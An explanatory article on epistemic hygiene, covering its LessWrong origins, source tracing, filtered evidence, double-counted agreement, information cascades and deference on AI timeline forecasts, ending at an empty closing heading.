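# Epistemic hygiene: tracing where beliefs come from and deciding what to pass on

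## What epistemic hygiene means and where the idea comes from

Epistemic hygiene refers to practices that help accurate beliefs spread through a community and keep inaccurate or biased ones from spreading. "Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief, and "hygiene" is an analogy to washing and sanitation, which limit the spread of disease. The definition comes from *Epistemic Hygiene*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, where members were still tagging new posts with the term in June 2026.

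LessWrong is an online forum and community for people who want to reason and decide better, with a strong interest in making powerful AI systems safe. *Effective altruism in depth* describes effective altruism as a research field and practical movement that looks for the best ways of doing good and tries to act on them. Both communities care about questions, such as the future of AI, that hardly any member can settle alone. Most of what a member believes about such a question comes from other people, so it matters how well members pass beliefs on.

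### The hand-washing analogy

The phrase "epistemic hygiene" got its present meaning from Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk's *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, posted on LessWrong on 5 March 2009. According to the EA Forum's history of LessWrong, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the site early that month, using essays written for an older group blog, Overcoming Bias.

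Salamon and Rayhawk begin with cholera. Where the disease can spread only from person to person, milder strains do better, because a strain that quickly confines its host to bed has few chances to infect anyone else. If sewage gets into the drinking water, even a bedridden host can infect the neighbours, so severity is much less of a disadvantage. Crediting a friend, Jennifer Rodriguez-Mueller, with the line of thought, they ask whether something similar happens to ideas, but offer no data. A religion that passes from parent to child might do better if it helps its holders raise children, while an idea that spreads by radio or newspaper might do well whatever it does to the people who hold it.

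The biology behind the story is less certain than it sounds, and the post itself links to critics. Ewald (1996), in *Guarding against the most dangerous emerging pathogens*, argued that waterborne spread favours harmful strains, and reported that deadlier diarrhoeal bacteria tend to be waterborne. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) reviewed the field in *The adaptive evolution of virulence* and found that cholera strains from places or times with cleaner water appear less virulent, but only in correlational studies. They knew of no experiment that had directly varied this route of transmission. The parent-to-child comparison has stronger support, because several experiments in the same review show that parasites become milder when more of their transmission runs from parent to offspring. These findings don't show whether ideas behave like parasites.

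The rest of the post uses an analogy to hand-washing, which doesn't depend on a theory of evolving strains. Children learn to wash their hands to protect themselves and others, and they do it without knowing whether their hands have germs on them that day. Salamon and Rayhawk wanted similarly simple habits that would let good beliefs through and hold bad ones back, even when the people spreading them "don't know which is which". A rule to repeat only true things wouldn't help, because everyone already thinks their own beliefs are true. The habits have to filter beliefs even when the person following them is sincerely wrong.

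One commenter drew a different lesson from the cholera example. The research behind it was mostly about water systems, which suggests that the surroundings people choose or build may matter more than their personal habits.

### The practices the post weighed

Salamon and Rayhawk found honesty, the obvious candidate, too vague. A sincere person passes on a carelessly formed opinion about politics, religion or a neighbour's character just as effectively as a sound one, so sincerity alone does not favour true beliefs over false ones. Honesty about one's evidence and the actual causes of one's belief does help. Suppose a man tells his friends that a local garage cheats its customers. If he adds that he heard this from a cousin whom the garage sacked, his friends can discount the claim even though he fully believes it. Salamon and Rayhawk thought a habit of looking for such causes in oneself and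 in the other person, which ordinary honesty does not require, would be just as valuable.

Under a stricter rule, people would pass on only what they have checked for themselves. Scholars cite original documents and experiments for a similar reason, and according to the post, the rule could help against beliefs that survive mainly because so many people already hold them, such as Aristotle's physics among medieval scholars. But nobody can check more than a tiny share of what they know, and a community whose members kept quiet about the rest would lose most of what they could teach each other. A commenter pointed out that some ideas, such as the Higgs boson, also can't be tested without other people's help.

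People can get much of the benefit with less effort if they keep talking but label what they say. *Naming beliefs* (Finney, 2008) publicised Rolf Nelson's suggestion to use separate words for one's own impressions and for beliefs that also take in other people's, and Salamon and Rayhawk liked the idea. Some languages build this sort of label into the grammar. Another commenter noted that in Eastern Pomo the verb takes one of four endings, depending on whether the speaker knows the thing directly, sensed it other than by sight, inferred it or heard it from someone. English speakers have to add a few words, such as "I heard from so-and-so that", but someone who repeats a rumour this way has at least verified that they heard it.

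The remaining two candidate norms concern pride. A community could give status to people who change their minds for good reasons, instead of taking it away from whoever "loses" a debate. Its members could also leave each other a line of retreat in all directions, by not using consistency or reputation to pressure someone into a new view or lock them into the old one. These norms might work because a person who would be embarrassed to retract a claim has a reason to keep defending and repeating it after the evidence for it has gone. Salamon and Rayhawk thought both norms would plausibly help if anyone could implement them. They knew of individuals who avoid sales tricks in argument, but had never seen a community take care that its members' opponents could back down gracefully.

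Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, proposed a public forum where people would argue as strongly as they could against one of their own favourite ideas. Another commenter worried that taking any side, even the opposite one, would create new attachments.

### Worries about the word "hygiene"

Salamon and Rayhawk thought the norms about pride are so rare because making it easy for a rival to change their mind doesn't fit human feelings about purity, whereas honesty and checking the evidence fit them fairly well. But a community that uses those feelings to support its norms may not be able to control them, and Salamon and Rayhawk asked whether purity instincts are too powerful and inflexible for this use. They also disliked the term "epistemic hygiene", which struck them as Orwellian and easy to abuse, but it stuck. They had asked readers for a better one and mentioned "good cognitive citizenship".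 LessWrong Wiki's *Epistemic hygiene*, an older version of the reference entry, traces that phrase to a conversation between Will Wilkinson and Yudkowsky.

Ribbonfarm's *The Limits of Epistemic Hygiene* (2017), an essay on a group blog, recalls that other fields adopted the word "hygiene" because of its prestige in the nineteenth century, and that "racial hygiene" was one result. The essay argues that "cleanliness" for ideas would include censorship and avoiding suspect sources. Preventing exposure would make sense if ideas infected people on contact, but the essay considers this implausible because people can entertain an idea without accepting it, and even children are selective about what they copy.

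This criticism applies only partly to the 2009 post. Salamon and Rayhawk's candidate rules cover what speakers pass on and how they label it, and none of them stops anyone from hearing anything. The danger lies more in how a community feels about people who break the rules, and a 2012 LessWrong discussion of these norms offers a small piece of evidence for it. One commenter compared reading a badly reasoned text to the disgust of watching others eat with dirty hands. Another described an argument about gun control as "epistemic sewer diving" and reported having become much less tolerant of stupidity. Neither proposed censoring anyone, but their disgust had already begun to shift from the reasoning to the people doing it.

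### The 2012 list

That discussion took place under Kaj Sotala's *What epistemic hygiene norms should there be?* (2012). Sotala wanted a list of norms that local LessWrong groups could choose from, reasoning that newcomers who had not read the site's core essays would not pick them up unprompted. The post credits Salamon and Rayhawk with coining the term. One commenter replied, "No, it's a lot older," but admitted to relying on memory. The commenter said the earlier form may have been "epistemological hygiene", and that a search of the archives of SL4, an older mailing list, had not turned it up. The phrase may well predate 2009, but nobody in the thread produced an earlier use.

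Sotala collected nineteen norms from posts and comments, in no particular order. They are easier to use if grouped by whether they apply when checking a belief, weighing it against what others think, or telling it to someone.

Several norms for checking a belief involve stating the reasons for it, then the reasons for those reasons, ideally aloud and with other people. One is to distrust evidence whose source you have forgotten, even if you once read the original yourself. Another is to imagine, before an argument, that someone has decisively refuted your main point. If you would not change your mind, that point was never your real reason, and the next step is to look for the one that was.

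Sotala's norms for weighing involve both record-keeping and temperament. Communities should keep a public record of how sincere and accurate people have been. People should assume the conditions least convenient for their own argument and should not mistake someone's opinion about facts for a statement of values. They should also judge bad ideas without judging the people who have them, which directly addresses the purity problem.

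The most concrete advice is about telling others what you believe. It includes answering questions with the facts that led to your conclusion as well as the conclusion, and admitting when you cannot remember where a claim came from. It also includes being careful about recommending books on controversial subjects outside your expertise, especially when they support your own side. The last piece of advice is to make clear, when you agree with someone, whether you have separate evidence for the claim or were persuaded by theirs. If you were persuaded by theirs, your agreement should not count as a further reason to believe the claim.

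The norms on the list are reasonable suggestions from people who had thought about the problem. Sotala presented them as suggestions and asked readers which were valuable and which were questionable. The post doesn't mention any tests of them.

### Two senses of the term, and why the difference matters

One commenter on Sotala's post said they had often used the term, apparently incorrectly, to mean any strategy for keeping one's own thinking in order. The official definition concerns how beliefs spread through a group. Both senses remain in use. The commenter also questioned whether the community sense adds anything if everyone already reasons well and communicates clearly.

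Answering this takes a way of measuring evidence. The usual one is Bayesian updating, a rule for how far a belief should move when new evidence comes in. DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby give it in its handiest form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is what they should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The strength of the evidence depends only on this ratio. A medical test that comes up positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones has a ratio of 3, and so does a test with rates of 60% and 20%. A positive result on either is therefore equally strong evidence, as *Introduction to Bayes' rule odds form* explains. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should change nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts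 against the claim.

Suppose a woman puts the odds at 1 to 4 that the town bridge will close for repairs this summer, a probability of 20%. She then reads a newspaper item that is eight times as likely to appear if the bridge is going to close as if it isn't. Multiplying her odds by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, so she should now put the probability at about 67%.

Suppose that her neighbour started from the same odds, read the same item and also arrived at 2 to 1. Neither knows what the other has read. Both tell a third person, truthfully and clearly, that they think a closure is twice as likely as not. This listener, who also began at 1 to 4, assumes that they learned of it separately and multiplies by 8 twice, reaching 16 to 1, or about 94%, when the evidence supports only 2 to 1. A third reader of the same newspaper would raise the odds to 128 to 1 without adding any evidence about the bridge.

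If the two neighbours had really had separate evidence, 16 to 1 would have been the right answer. Salamon and Rayhawk similarly argue in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* that the best combination of two opinions is sometimes more extreme than either, rather than somewhere in between. This depends on whether the evidence is separate, which nobody can tell from the opinions alone. Commenters discussing the post on Overcoming Bias worked out that likelihood ratios may be multiplied only if the observations are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. Real evidence often fails this condition. For example, a single sloppy laboratory or mixed-up blood sample could be behind three positive tests for breast cancer that look like separate facts.

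The objector might reply that the neighbours communicated badly, and that clear communication would have included mentioning the newspaper. That may be right, but then clear communication includes one of the norms on Sotala's list. Each neighbour had the right odds without mentioning the newspaper, so nothing in their own reasoning called for it, and only the listener needed to know. The neighbours didn't have to realise that they shared a source. If each had just named their own, the listener could have noticed the overlap and stopped at 2 to 1.

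## Tracing a belief to its source and testing it

The listener in the bridge example went wrong because neither neighbour named a source. People often can't name the source of their own beliefs either. DaystarEld's *Information Hygiene* (2025), a LessWrong essay that grew out of a class, opens by asking whether loud noises cause avalanches. At least seven in ten people in DaystarEld's audiences nod, and the others mostly suspect a trick. Hardly any of them can have watched an avalanche start, and they are more likely to have seen one in a cartoon or a film. A commenter who linked to the Utah Avalanche Center's answers wrote that they had been thinking of a close explosion or a sonic boom, and that a scream wouldn't be enough.

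DaystarEld's remedy is origin tracing. If you did not sense something yourself, somebody told you about it, and textbooks and video footage count as telling. To trace a belief, you ask who told you and why you believed them, since you may have done so only because they sounded confident. You also ask when they told you, because newer evidence may have come out since or the original study may have failed to replicate. Then you ask how they knew. If they were repeating something, you ask the same questions about whoever told them, and so on back to the person who made the observation.

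People often repeat claims without checking them, so a claim that has passed through several people has not necessarily survived several checks. Any of those people may also have misremembered or misquoted what they heard.

### How far back to go

Nobody can trace every belief to its source. DaystarEld says that how far to go depends on how much error you can tolerate and how much depends on the belief. A rough test is to multiply the chance that another step back would change what you do by the harm of acting on a wrong belief, then compare the result with the effort. A skier who thinks a slope is safe from avalanches as long as everyone keeps quiet should look it up before setting out, but someone who lives in flat country doesn't need to.

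Some checks are easy enough to do often. When one person criticises another for saying something, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggests finding the original and reading enough of it to see whether the criticism is fair (*Minimal-trust investigations*, 2021). This doesn't require an opinion on who is right. He has found so many mischaracterisations this way that he no longer trusts by default any claim about what someone said, even when it comes with a quotation.

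The minimal-trust investigation is at the other extreme. You suspend your trust in other people's judgement and dig until you can keep up with the experts on one narrow question. Karnofsky's main example is the case for giving out insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. The usual short version is that randomised trials show nets save lives, a respected review estimates that they save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected, and a net costs a few dollars.

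Karnofsky read the whole review and many of the trials behind it. The researchers had worked hard to make sure people used their nets, sometimes visiting daily or weekly, which charities don't do. The most recent trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. The trials therefore couldn't show whether people today use their nets, or whether mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide. GiveWell had to look for other data, question the charities and watch nets being handed out.

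Some people reassured GiveWell that malaria falls wherever nets are distributed. In at least one case, the figures behind this claim were estimates from a model that assumed nets reduce malaria. Anyone who didn't check how the figures were produced would have mistaken them for independent evidence that nets work.

The case for nets mostly held up. Karnofsky's best guess was that people used them properly 60–80% of the time, about as often as in the trials, though he still worried about resistance. He did this work around 2012 and calls his conclusions outdated. He also says that most such investigations leave far more doubt than this one did, and that they take so long that 99% of what he believes still rests on trust. They also teach him more generally which kinds of claim tend to hold up when checked.

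### Forgotten sources

Often the tracing stops at once because you can't remember who told you. The advice on Sotala's list to distrust such evidence applies here. You can no longer judge how strong the evidence was, though forgetting the source doesn't make the claim less likely to be true. A belief about avalanches might have come from a mountain guide or a cartoon, and by now it may feel equally familiar either way.

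If the belief matters, it's worth looking for a source again and judging the new one on its merits. It's better to search for the question than for the answer you remember, because a search for "loud noises cause avalanches" will tend to find pages that agree. If nothing turns up, it's reasonable to go most of the way back to what you would have thought without the memory. DaystarEld also suggests noting the circumstances whenever something changes your mind, which would save you the search next time.

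### How the evidence was selected

A source can be easy to find and truthful but still mislead. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. But the arguer can leave out any signs that point the other way. If you simply updated on each true statement, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make you believe anything.

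This is filtered evidence, because someone selected it before it reached you, and you have to weigh the selection too. The evidence includes both the blue stamp on the box and the fact that a person with something to sell chose to mention it.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and you don't know which. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they chose in advance to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they always report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

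The same calculation works for research. Suppose a study supports a claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. One supporting study then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If you take three studies at random and all of them support the claim, the ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, which would raise a belief from 50% to 77%.

Now suppose that an advocate shows you three supporting studies picked from twenty. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the advocate was to find three, which is almost certain if the claim is true and still 99.6% likely if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1, so the three studies should leave your estimate at 50%. The table gives the results for other numbers of studies, assuming that the studies are independent and that the advocate always shows you three supporting ones if at least three exist.

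| Studies to pick from | Chance of finding three if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6.4% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 2.2 | 68% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 83.3% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 1.0 | 50% |

*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that for many false claims, an arguer with ordinary resources can't put together a convincing case. The middle rows support this. So it helps to ask how much evidence the advocate had to choose from, and it helps even more to find the evidence they left out. If twelve of the twenty studies support the claim, the full set has a ratio of about 5, which is stronger evidence than the three random studies gave.

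When you can't get all the evidence, you can listen to an advocate for the other side. Courts rely on this because one side or the other has a motive to bring up each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but many real questions have more.

### Checking for motivated updating

People also filter evidence for themselves. In Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line*, the curious inquirer adds up the signs on the boxes before writing down a conclusion, while the clever arguer's conclusion depends only on which box's owner paid more. Someone who wants a belief to be true can behave like the arguer without being paid. Changing a belief in the direction you want rather than the direction the evidence supports is called motivated updating.

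In probability theory, if a positive test result would raise your belief in a claim, a negative result has to lower it. Suppose you believe a claim at 0.6, so it is true in 60 of 100 equally likely situations. You are about to run a test that has a 0.5 probability of giving a positive result, which would raise your belief to 0.8. Then 50 of the 100 situations give a positive result, and the claim is true in 40 of those. The test can't change the total number of situations in which the claim is true, so it is true in only 20 of the other 50, and a negative result has to lower your belief to 0.4.

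In general, where H is the claim, E is the evidence and ¬E is its absence:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|¬E) × P(¬E)

With the numbers above, 0.6 = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5. The left side is your current belief, and the right side is the average of your possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave the rule its name on LessWrong. Statisticians call it the law of total expectation.

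The two moves can differ in size. You can be 90% sure that tomorrow's news will raise your belief from 0.6 to 0.65, as long as it would otherwise fall to 0.15. But you can't expect to end up more confident on average, because then you should already be more confident.

Yudkowsky's historical example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. In these trials, a wicked life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were thought to try to seem virtuous. Either argument might have persuaded someone who heard only that one. But if a wicked life makes guilt more likely, a good life must make it less likely.

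Hoping to be convinced can produce a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose the person in the first example wants the claim to be true. A positive result raises their confidence to 0.8, as it should. After a negative result, they find a flaw in the test and stay at 0.6. Before seeing any result, their expected confidence is therefore 0.7, which breaks the rule. After enough such tests, they would be nearly certain whether or not the claim was true.

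A patient can hope that a lump is harmless and still read the biopsy correctly, so DaystarEld slightly overstates the case in writing that if you notice yourself hoping to be convinced, something has gone wrong. Still, that hope is a good reason to write down, before looking, what you will believe after each possible result, and to check that the average of those beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is, matches what you believe now. Writing down in advance what an unwelcome result would mean makes it much harder to invent a flaw in the test later.

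### Teaching people to check sources

Researchers have tested one part of this procedure, finding out who is behind a claim, in classrooms. Professional fact-checkers do this by lateral reading. They leave an unfamiliar web page and open new tabs to look up its publisher in other sources.

Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tried teaching lateral reading in high school government classes. Education Week (2020) reported that the researchers randomly chose three of the study's six schools to use the new material. Teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months, and the analysis compared 271 students who took them with 228 in regular classes. The test tasks included judging a climate change website sponsored by fossil fuel companies and choosing between a well-sourced Wikipedia entry and a less reliable page on a university's web address.

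The students who took the lessons improved significantly more than the others. Wineburg (2025), in *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking*, writes that they "nearly doubled" in their ability to find good information compared with the control group, but we can't tell from this how many tasks they still got wrong. The study also randomised only six schools, all in one district, and the researchers were testing lessons they had designed themselves.

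Other teams have since found similar effects. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, covered 2,278 school students, some of whom were compared with a group taught by the same teachers. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging sources. Of the four approaches it compared, lateral reading had the largest average effect, at 0.55 standard deviations. This would put the average student who had the lessons ahead of about 71% of those who hadn't.

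The results varied so much that, by Fendt and colleagues' estimates, a new study of lateral reading could find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one. Across all four approaches, lessons improved how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29). People seem to learn the routine more easily than they learn to use it to judge credibility correctly.

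It isn't clear how long the benefit lasts. In a randomised trial with 2,666 adults in Germany, reported in *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), training in lateral reading or in searching for specific claims brought small improvements, some too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later the trained groups were no longer distinguishable from the control group, partly because everyone had improved. A classroom course for college students did better, according to FORRT's *Fostering teenagers' assessment of information reliability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. Its effects lasted until a delayed test, at least in tasks that explicitly required students to use information about the source, but remembering to check without being asked may be harder.

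### Tools that could do the tracing

Much of this work is tedious, and software might do some of it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes one such system in *Design Sketches* (December 2025). An AI model would break a document into separate claims and follow each claim's citations back towards the original data. It would then score every link for reliability and look for circular citations, such as the one GiveWell found in the malaria figures. A reader could tap on a claim to see the whole chain.

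Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but warns that errors could build up as models work on other models' output. If a model read each link correctly 95% of the time, it would get all five links in a chain right only 77% of the time. The full system would also be expensive, and most useful only once it covered a lot of material. Forethought therefore suggests building useful parts first. One of its smaller ideas is a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it, which would automate the easiest of Karnofsky's checks.

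A reader of DaystarEld's essay proposed a browser extension that would pool users' judgements of what is true online. Another replied that the extension would need trustworthy users from the start and could otherwise spread hoaxes just as easily. Forethought's reliability scores face a similar problem, because someone has to decide what makes a source reliable, and people who distrust the scores will ignore them.

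### Too much scepticism

Most of the checks in this procedure can give you a reason to believe something less, and you can overdo them. DaystarEld compares this to an autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack healthy tissue. Someone who overdoes the checks may reject true and useful information, or oppose ideas just because they are popular. For example, a person who dismissed all research as cherry-picked would stay at 50% after seeing the three random studies, when they should have moved to 77%.

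People rarely apply this sort of doubt evenly. Yudkowsky warns against using filtering as an excuse to ignore any argument you dislike. If an argument annoys you, you have probably already taken a side and know its best points, so you have no reason to assume you're missing facts in its favour. The blue stamp is still evidence, even if it was filtered. Suspicion is most warranted when a subject is new to you and you have heard only one side. Someone who looks for filtering only in unwelcome evidence also breaks the expected-posterior rule, because they discount almost all bad news while counting good news in full.

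People can check sources without coming to distrust everything. In the German trial, training in lateral reading reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, and training in searching for specific claims increased trust in trustworthy ones. Neither showed signs of backfiring.

Suspicion based on appearances is less reliable. A sample lesson in the supplementary materials to Wineburg and colleagues' study uses the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out bed nets. The teacher first points out features that might make a visitor wary: a .com address, a plain design and red donation tabs. None of these features bears on whether the charity is reliable. The students then look elsewhere and learn that GiveWell rates it as highly cost-effective. They can learn this in one lesson because people at GiveWell spent far longer reading the trials and checking how people use the nets.

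## Separating your own judgement from what you take on trust

The students who looked up the Against Malaria Foundation ended up trusting GiveWell. Most people who trace a belief likewise end up relying on someone who knows more than they do. They still have to decide how far to move towards that person's opinion, and what to say when someone asks what they think.

Deference means moving towards someone's opinion because they hold it, rather than because of the reasons they give. It's often sensible, but a person who defers no longer adds a separate opinion, and listeners usually can't tell who has deferred.

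### Two beliefs about one question

In a comment on Overcoming Bias, Rolf Nelson suggested having a separate name for people's own impressions. On 12 April 2008, Finney wrote a post about the suggestion and asked readers for a name. According to EA Forum's *Independent impression*, Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression" and Salamon was among those who seconded it, though "first impression" and "uncorrected impression" were also considered. Finney thought independent impressions were arguably the more helpful beliefs to hear, even for majoritarians, who usually side with the majority. A majoritarian needs to know how many people reached a view by themselves, and can't find out if everyone reports a view that already leans towards the majority.

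In *Independent impressions* (2021), Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA, distinguishes your independent impression from your all-things-considered belief. Your independent impression is what you would believe if you ignored the fact that other people believe what they do, but still considered any of their reasons you know. Your all-things-considered belief also takes into account their opinions and how trustworthy their judgement seems.

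MichaelA tries to keep independent impressions separate from all-things-considered beliefs, to feel comfortable reporting an independent impression even when people with more expertise disagree, and to make clear which of the two is being reported. MichaelA tries always to base decisions on the all-things-considered belief. For example, MichaelA found it plausible that humanity is more likely to end up in a permanent dystopia than to go extinct, and thought the risk of dystopia deserved more attention. Few of the people who had thought a lot about such risks seemed to agree, so MichaelA moved towards their view when choosing what to work on. MichaelA still sometimes reports the original impression, because a community that hears only adjusted views can become too certain and too uniform.

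### Counting one source five times

Suppose you put a claim at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and five friends each offer you evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If their evidence is independent, you multiply the odds by 3 five times and reach 243 to 9, or about 96%. If all five read the same article, you multiply only once and reach 3 to 9, or 25%. Two independent sources among the five friends would bring you to 50%, and three to 75%. Reaching 96% from a single article would be double-counting, the mistake the listener made in the bridge example.

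Salamon and Rayhawk's rule, to share likelihood ratios and not posterior beliefs, deals with part of this problem. A posterior mixes what someone thought beforehand with what they have learned since, and a listener can't separate the two. If each friend also started at 10% and then saw something about three times as likely if the claim is true, each now believes it at 25%. Five people saying "25%" sound as though they agree that the claim is probably false, but if their evidence is separate, together it supports a belief of 96%. A friend who says "I saw something that's about three times as likely if this is true" shares only what they learned. The listener still has to ask where each friend saw it, to check that the evidence is separate.

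Deference causes the same trouble without any shared article. In an example from *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017), Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. Beatrice respects Adam's judgement and moves to 60%, while Adam stays at 80%. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, then averages the three current estimates and gets 60%. The average of their three separate impressions is only 53%. Charlie has counted Adam's impression one and a half times and Beatrice's half a time, and he couldn't have known this from the numbers alone.

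Zach Barnett's *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a medical case. Two equally good doctors reach opposite diagnoses and then compare notes. One suspends judgement, and the other stays confident. A patient who hears from both may side with the confident doctor, although the other's modesty is no evidence of who was right. If you plan to tell a second doctor what the first one thought, it may make sense to ask explicitly for an independent assessment.

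### When agreement stops adding evidence

In an information cascade, each person follows those before them, so later agreement adds little or no evidence. Anderson and Holt (1997) produced cascades experimentally in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. In each sequence, six people took turns publicly predicting which of two urns was in use, and correct predictions earned money. Before predicting, each person saw a private draw from the urn, which indicated the right urn two times in three. They also knew the earlier predictions, but not the earlier draws.

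A single draw therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the first two people both say urn A, and both went by their own draws, the odds on A are 4 to 1. A third person whose draw points to B should lower the odds only to 2 to 1, and so should still say A. The fourth person learns nothing from the third person's answer, because it would have been A after either draw. Everyone later is in the same position as the third person, so a hundred people could agree on A based on only two draws.

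Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early predictions leaned one way, but people didn't always follow them. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that people went against a cascade more than 25% of the time when their own draw contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their draw supported it. Their formulas imply that if everyone reasoned perfectly, and trusted their own draw in a tie, one cascade in five would settle on the wrong urn, no matter how many people were in line. If 40 people instead showed each other their draws and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

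Goeree and colleagues then ran longer sequences, of 20 or 40 people. Cascades formed in all 322 sequences, but only 25 lasted to the end. On average, 84% of the people who broke a cascade had a draw that contradicted it. When a cascade on the other urn replaced a broken one, the change was more often from wrong to right than the reverse. In theory, the people who broke cascades made a mistake, since following would have given each of them a better chance of being paid. But they were in effect reporting an independent impression, which everyone after them could learn from.

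Participants in these experiments could only name an urn. People who discuss forecasts can also explain what they saw, and doing so should make a cascade easier to break.

### Whom people follow on AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as matching humans at most work. Many people in AI safety have one, but few have time to work one out from scratch. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were treating each other's forecasts as independent impressions when everything they knew came from the same ten or so people. They would then think they had more evidence than they did and be too confident. Groups whose members mostly talked to each other might also converge on a date for no good reason.

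One commenter on the post remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon reach some threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter asked a couple of those trusted people, who gave the same answer and mentioned Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. The dozen people had picked a good source, but anyone who counted them as a dozen independent sources would have been far too confident.

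Clarke suggests that people say whom they are deferring to, and how. Someone might say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into a published model and got 2030, but can't vouch for the model's assumptions. Someone else might say that they defer to one forecaster who seems to have thought about the question most. Saying that you don't know whom to defer to is also useful.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey that asked 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting work many in these communities knew. Each was given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone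 below them. Because some of these people rely on similar assumptions or arguments, Clarke also grouped answers into clusters. One, named after the funder Open Philanthropy, included Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and "Bioanchors", a forecasting framework. Another included Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI.

The results support the suspicion only in part. A few names dominated, but the answers were more varied than Clarke had expected, and more people relied on their own view. The answers may still understate deference, since some of the people named less often probably deferred to those named more often. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and a commenter suspected that some would rather not admit to having no view of their own. They weren't asked how much weight they gave each name, and they had to decide for themselves how much thought turns deference into an independent impression.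 The survey covered one group of forum users before much of the recent progress in AI, so it's more useful as history than as a guide to whom people defer to now.

### What happened to the "AI 2027" forecasts

A more recent case shows forecasts changing as people repeat them, and forecasters influencing each other. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published a scenario called "AI 2027" in April 2025. When it released a new model at the end of the year, several newspapers and magazines reported that the predicted date had moved later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group's January 2026 reply, lists several errors in these articles.

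One error was to confuse the most likely year with the median, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that an event will have happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening next year, 15% the year after, 10% in the third year and 8% in the fourth, with the rest spread thinly over later years, the most likely year is the first but the median falls in the fourth. The articles compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the new model's output for median settings, so part of the "delay" came from switching between two kinds of number.

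Several articles also presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's view, taking them from the model's website, which opened with Lifland's settings. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Comparing the 2027 in the title with Lifland's new date would suggest a delay of about eight years, although neither forecaster's median had moved by more than about four. The group accepted some of the blame for not displaying the comparable numbers prominently. It changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings and published newer forecasts in April 2026.

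The same post records why the two forecasters changed their minds. In mid-2024 Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. That August, Kokotajlo gave a median of late 2029 and mentioned a good conversation with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt.

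Some of this is what people should do with a good argument, and an independent impression can include it. But Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts are not separate pieces of evidence, because the two forecasters share a model and have learned from each other. Lifland's shift in 2024 is harder to interpret. It may have been an improvement if the people with shorter timelines had good reasons, but nobody can now check which reasons they were.

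### How much to defer

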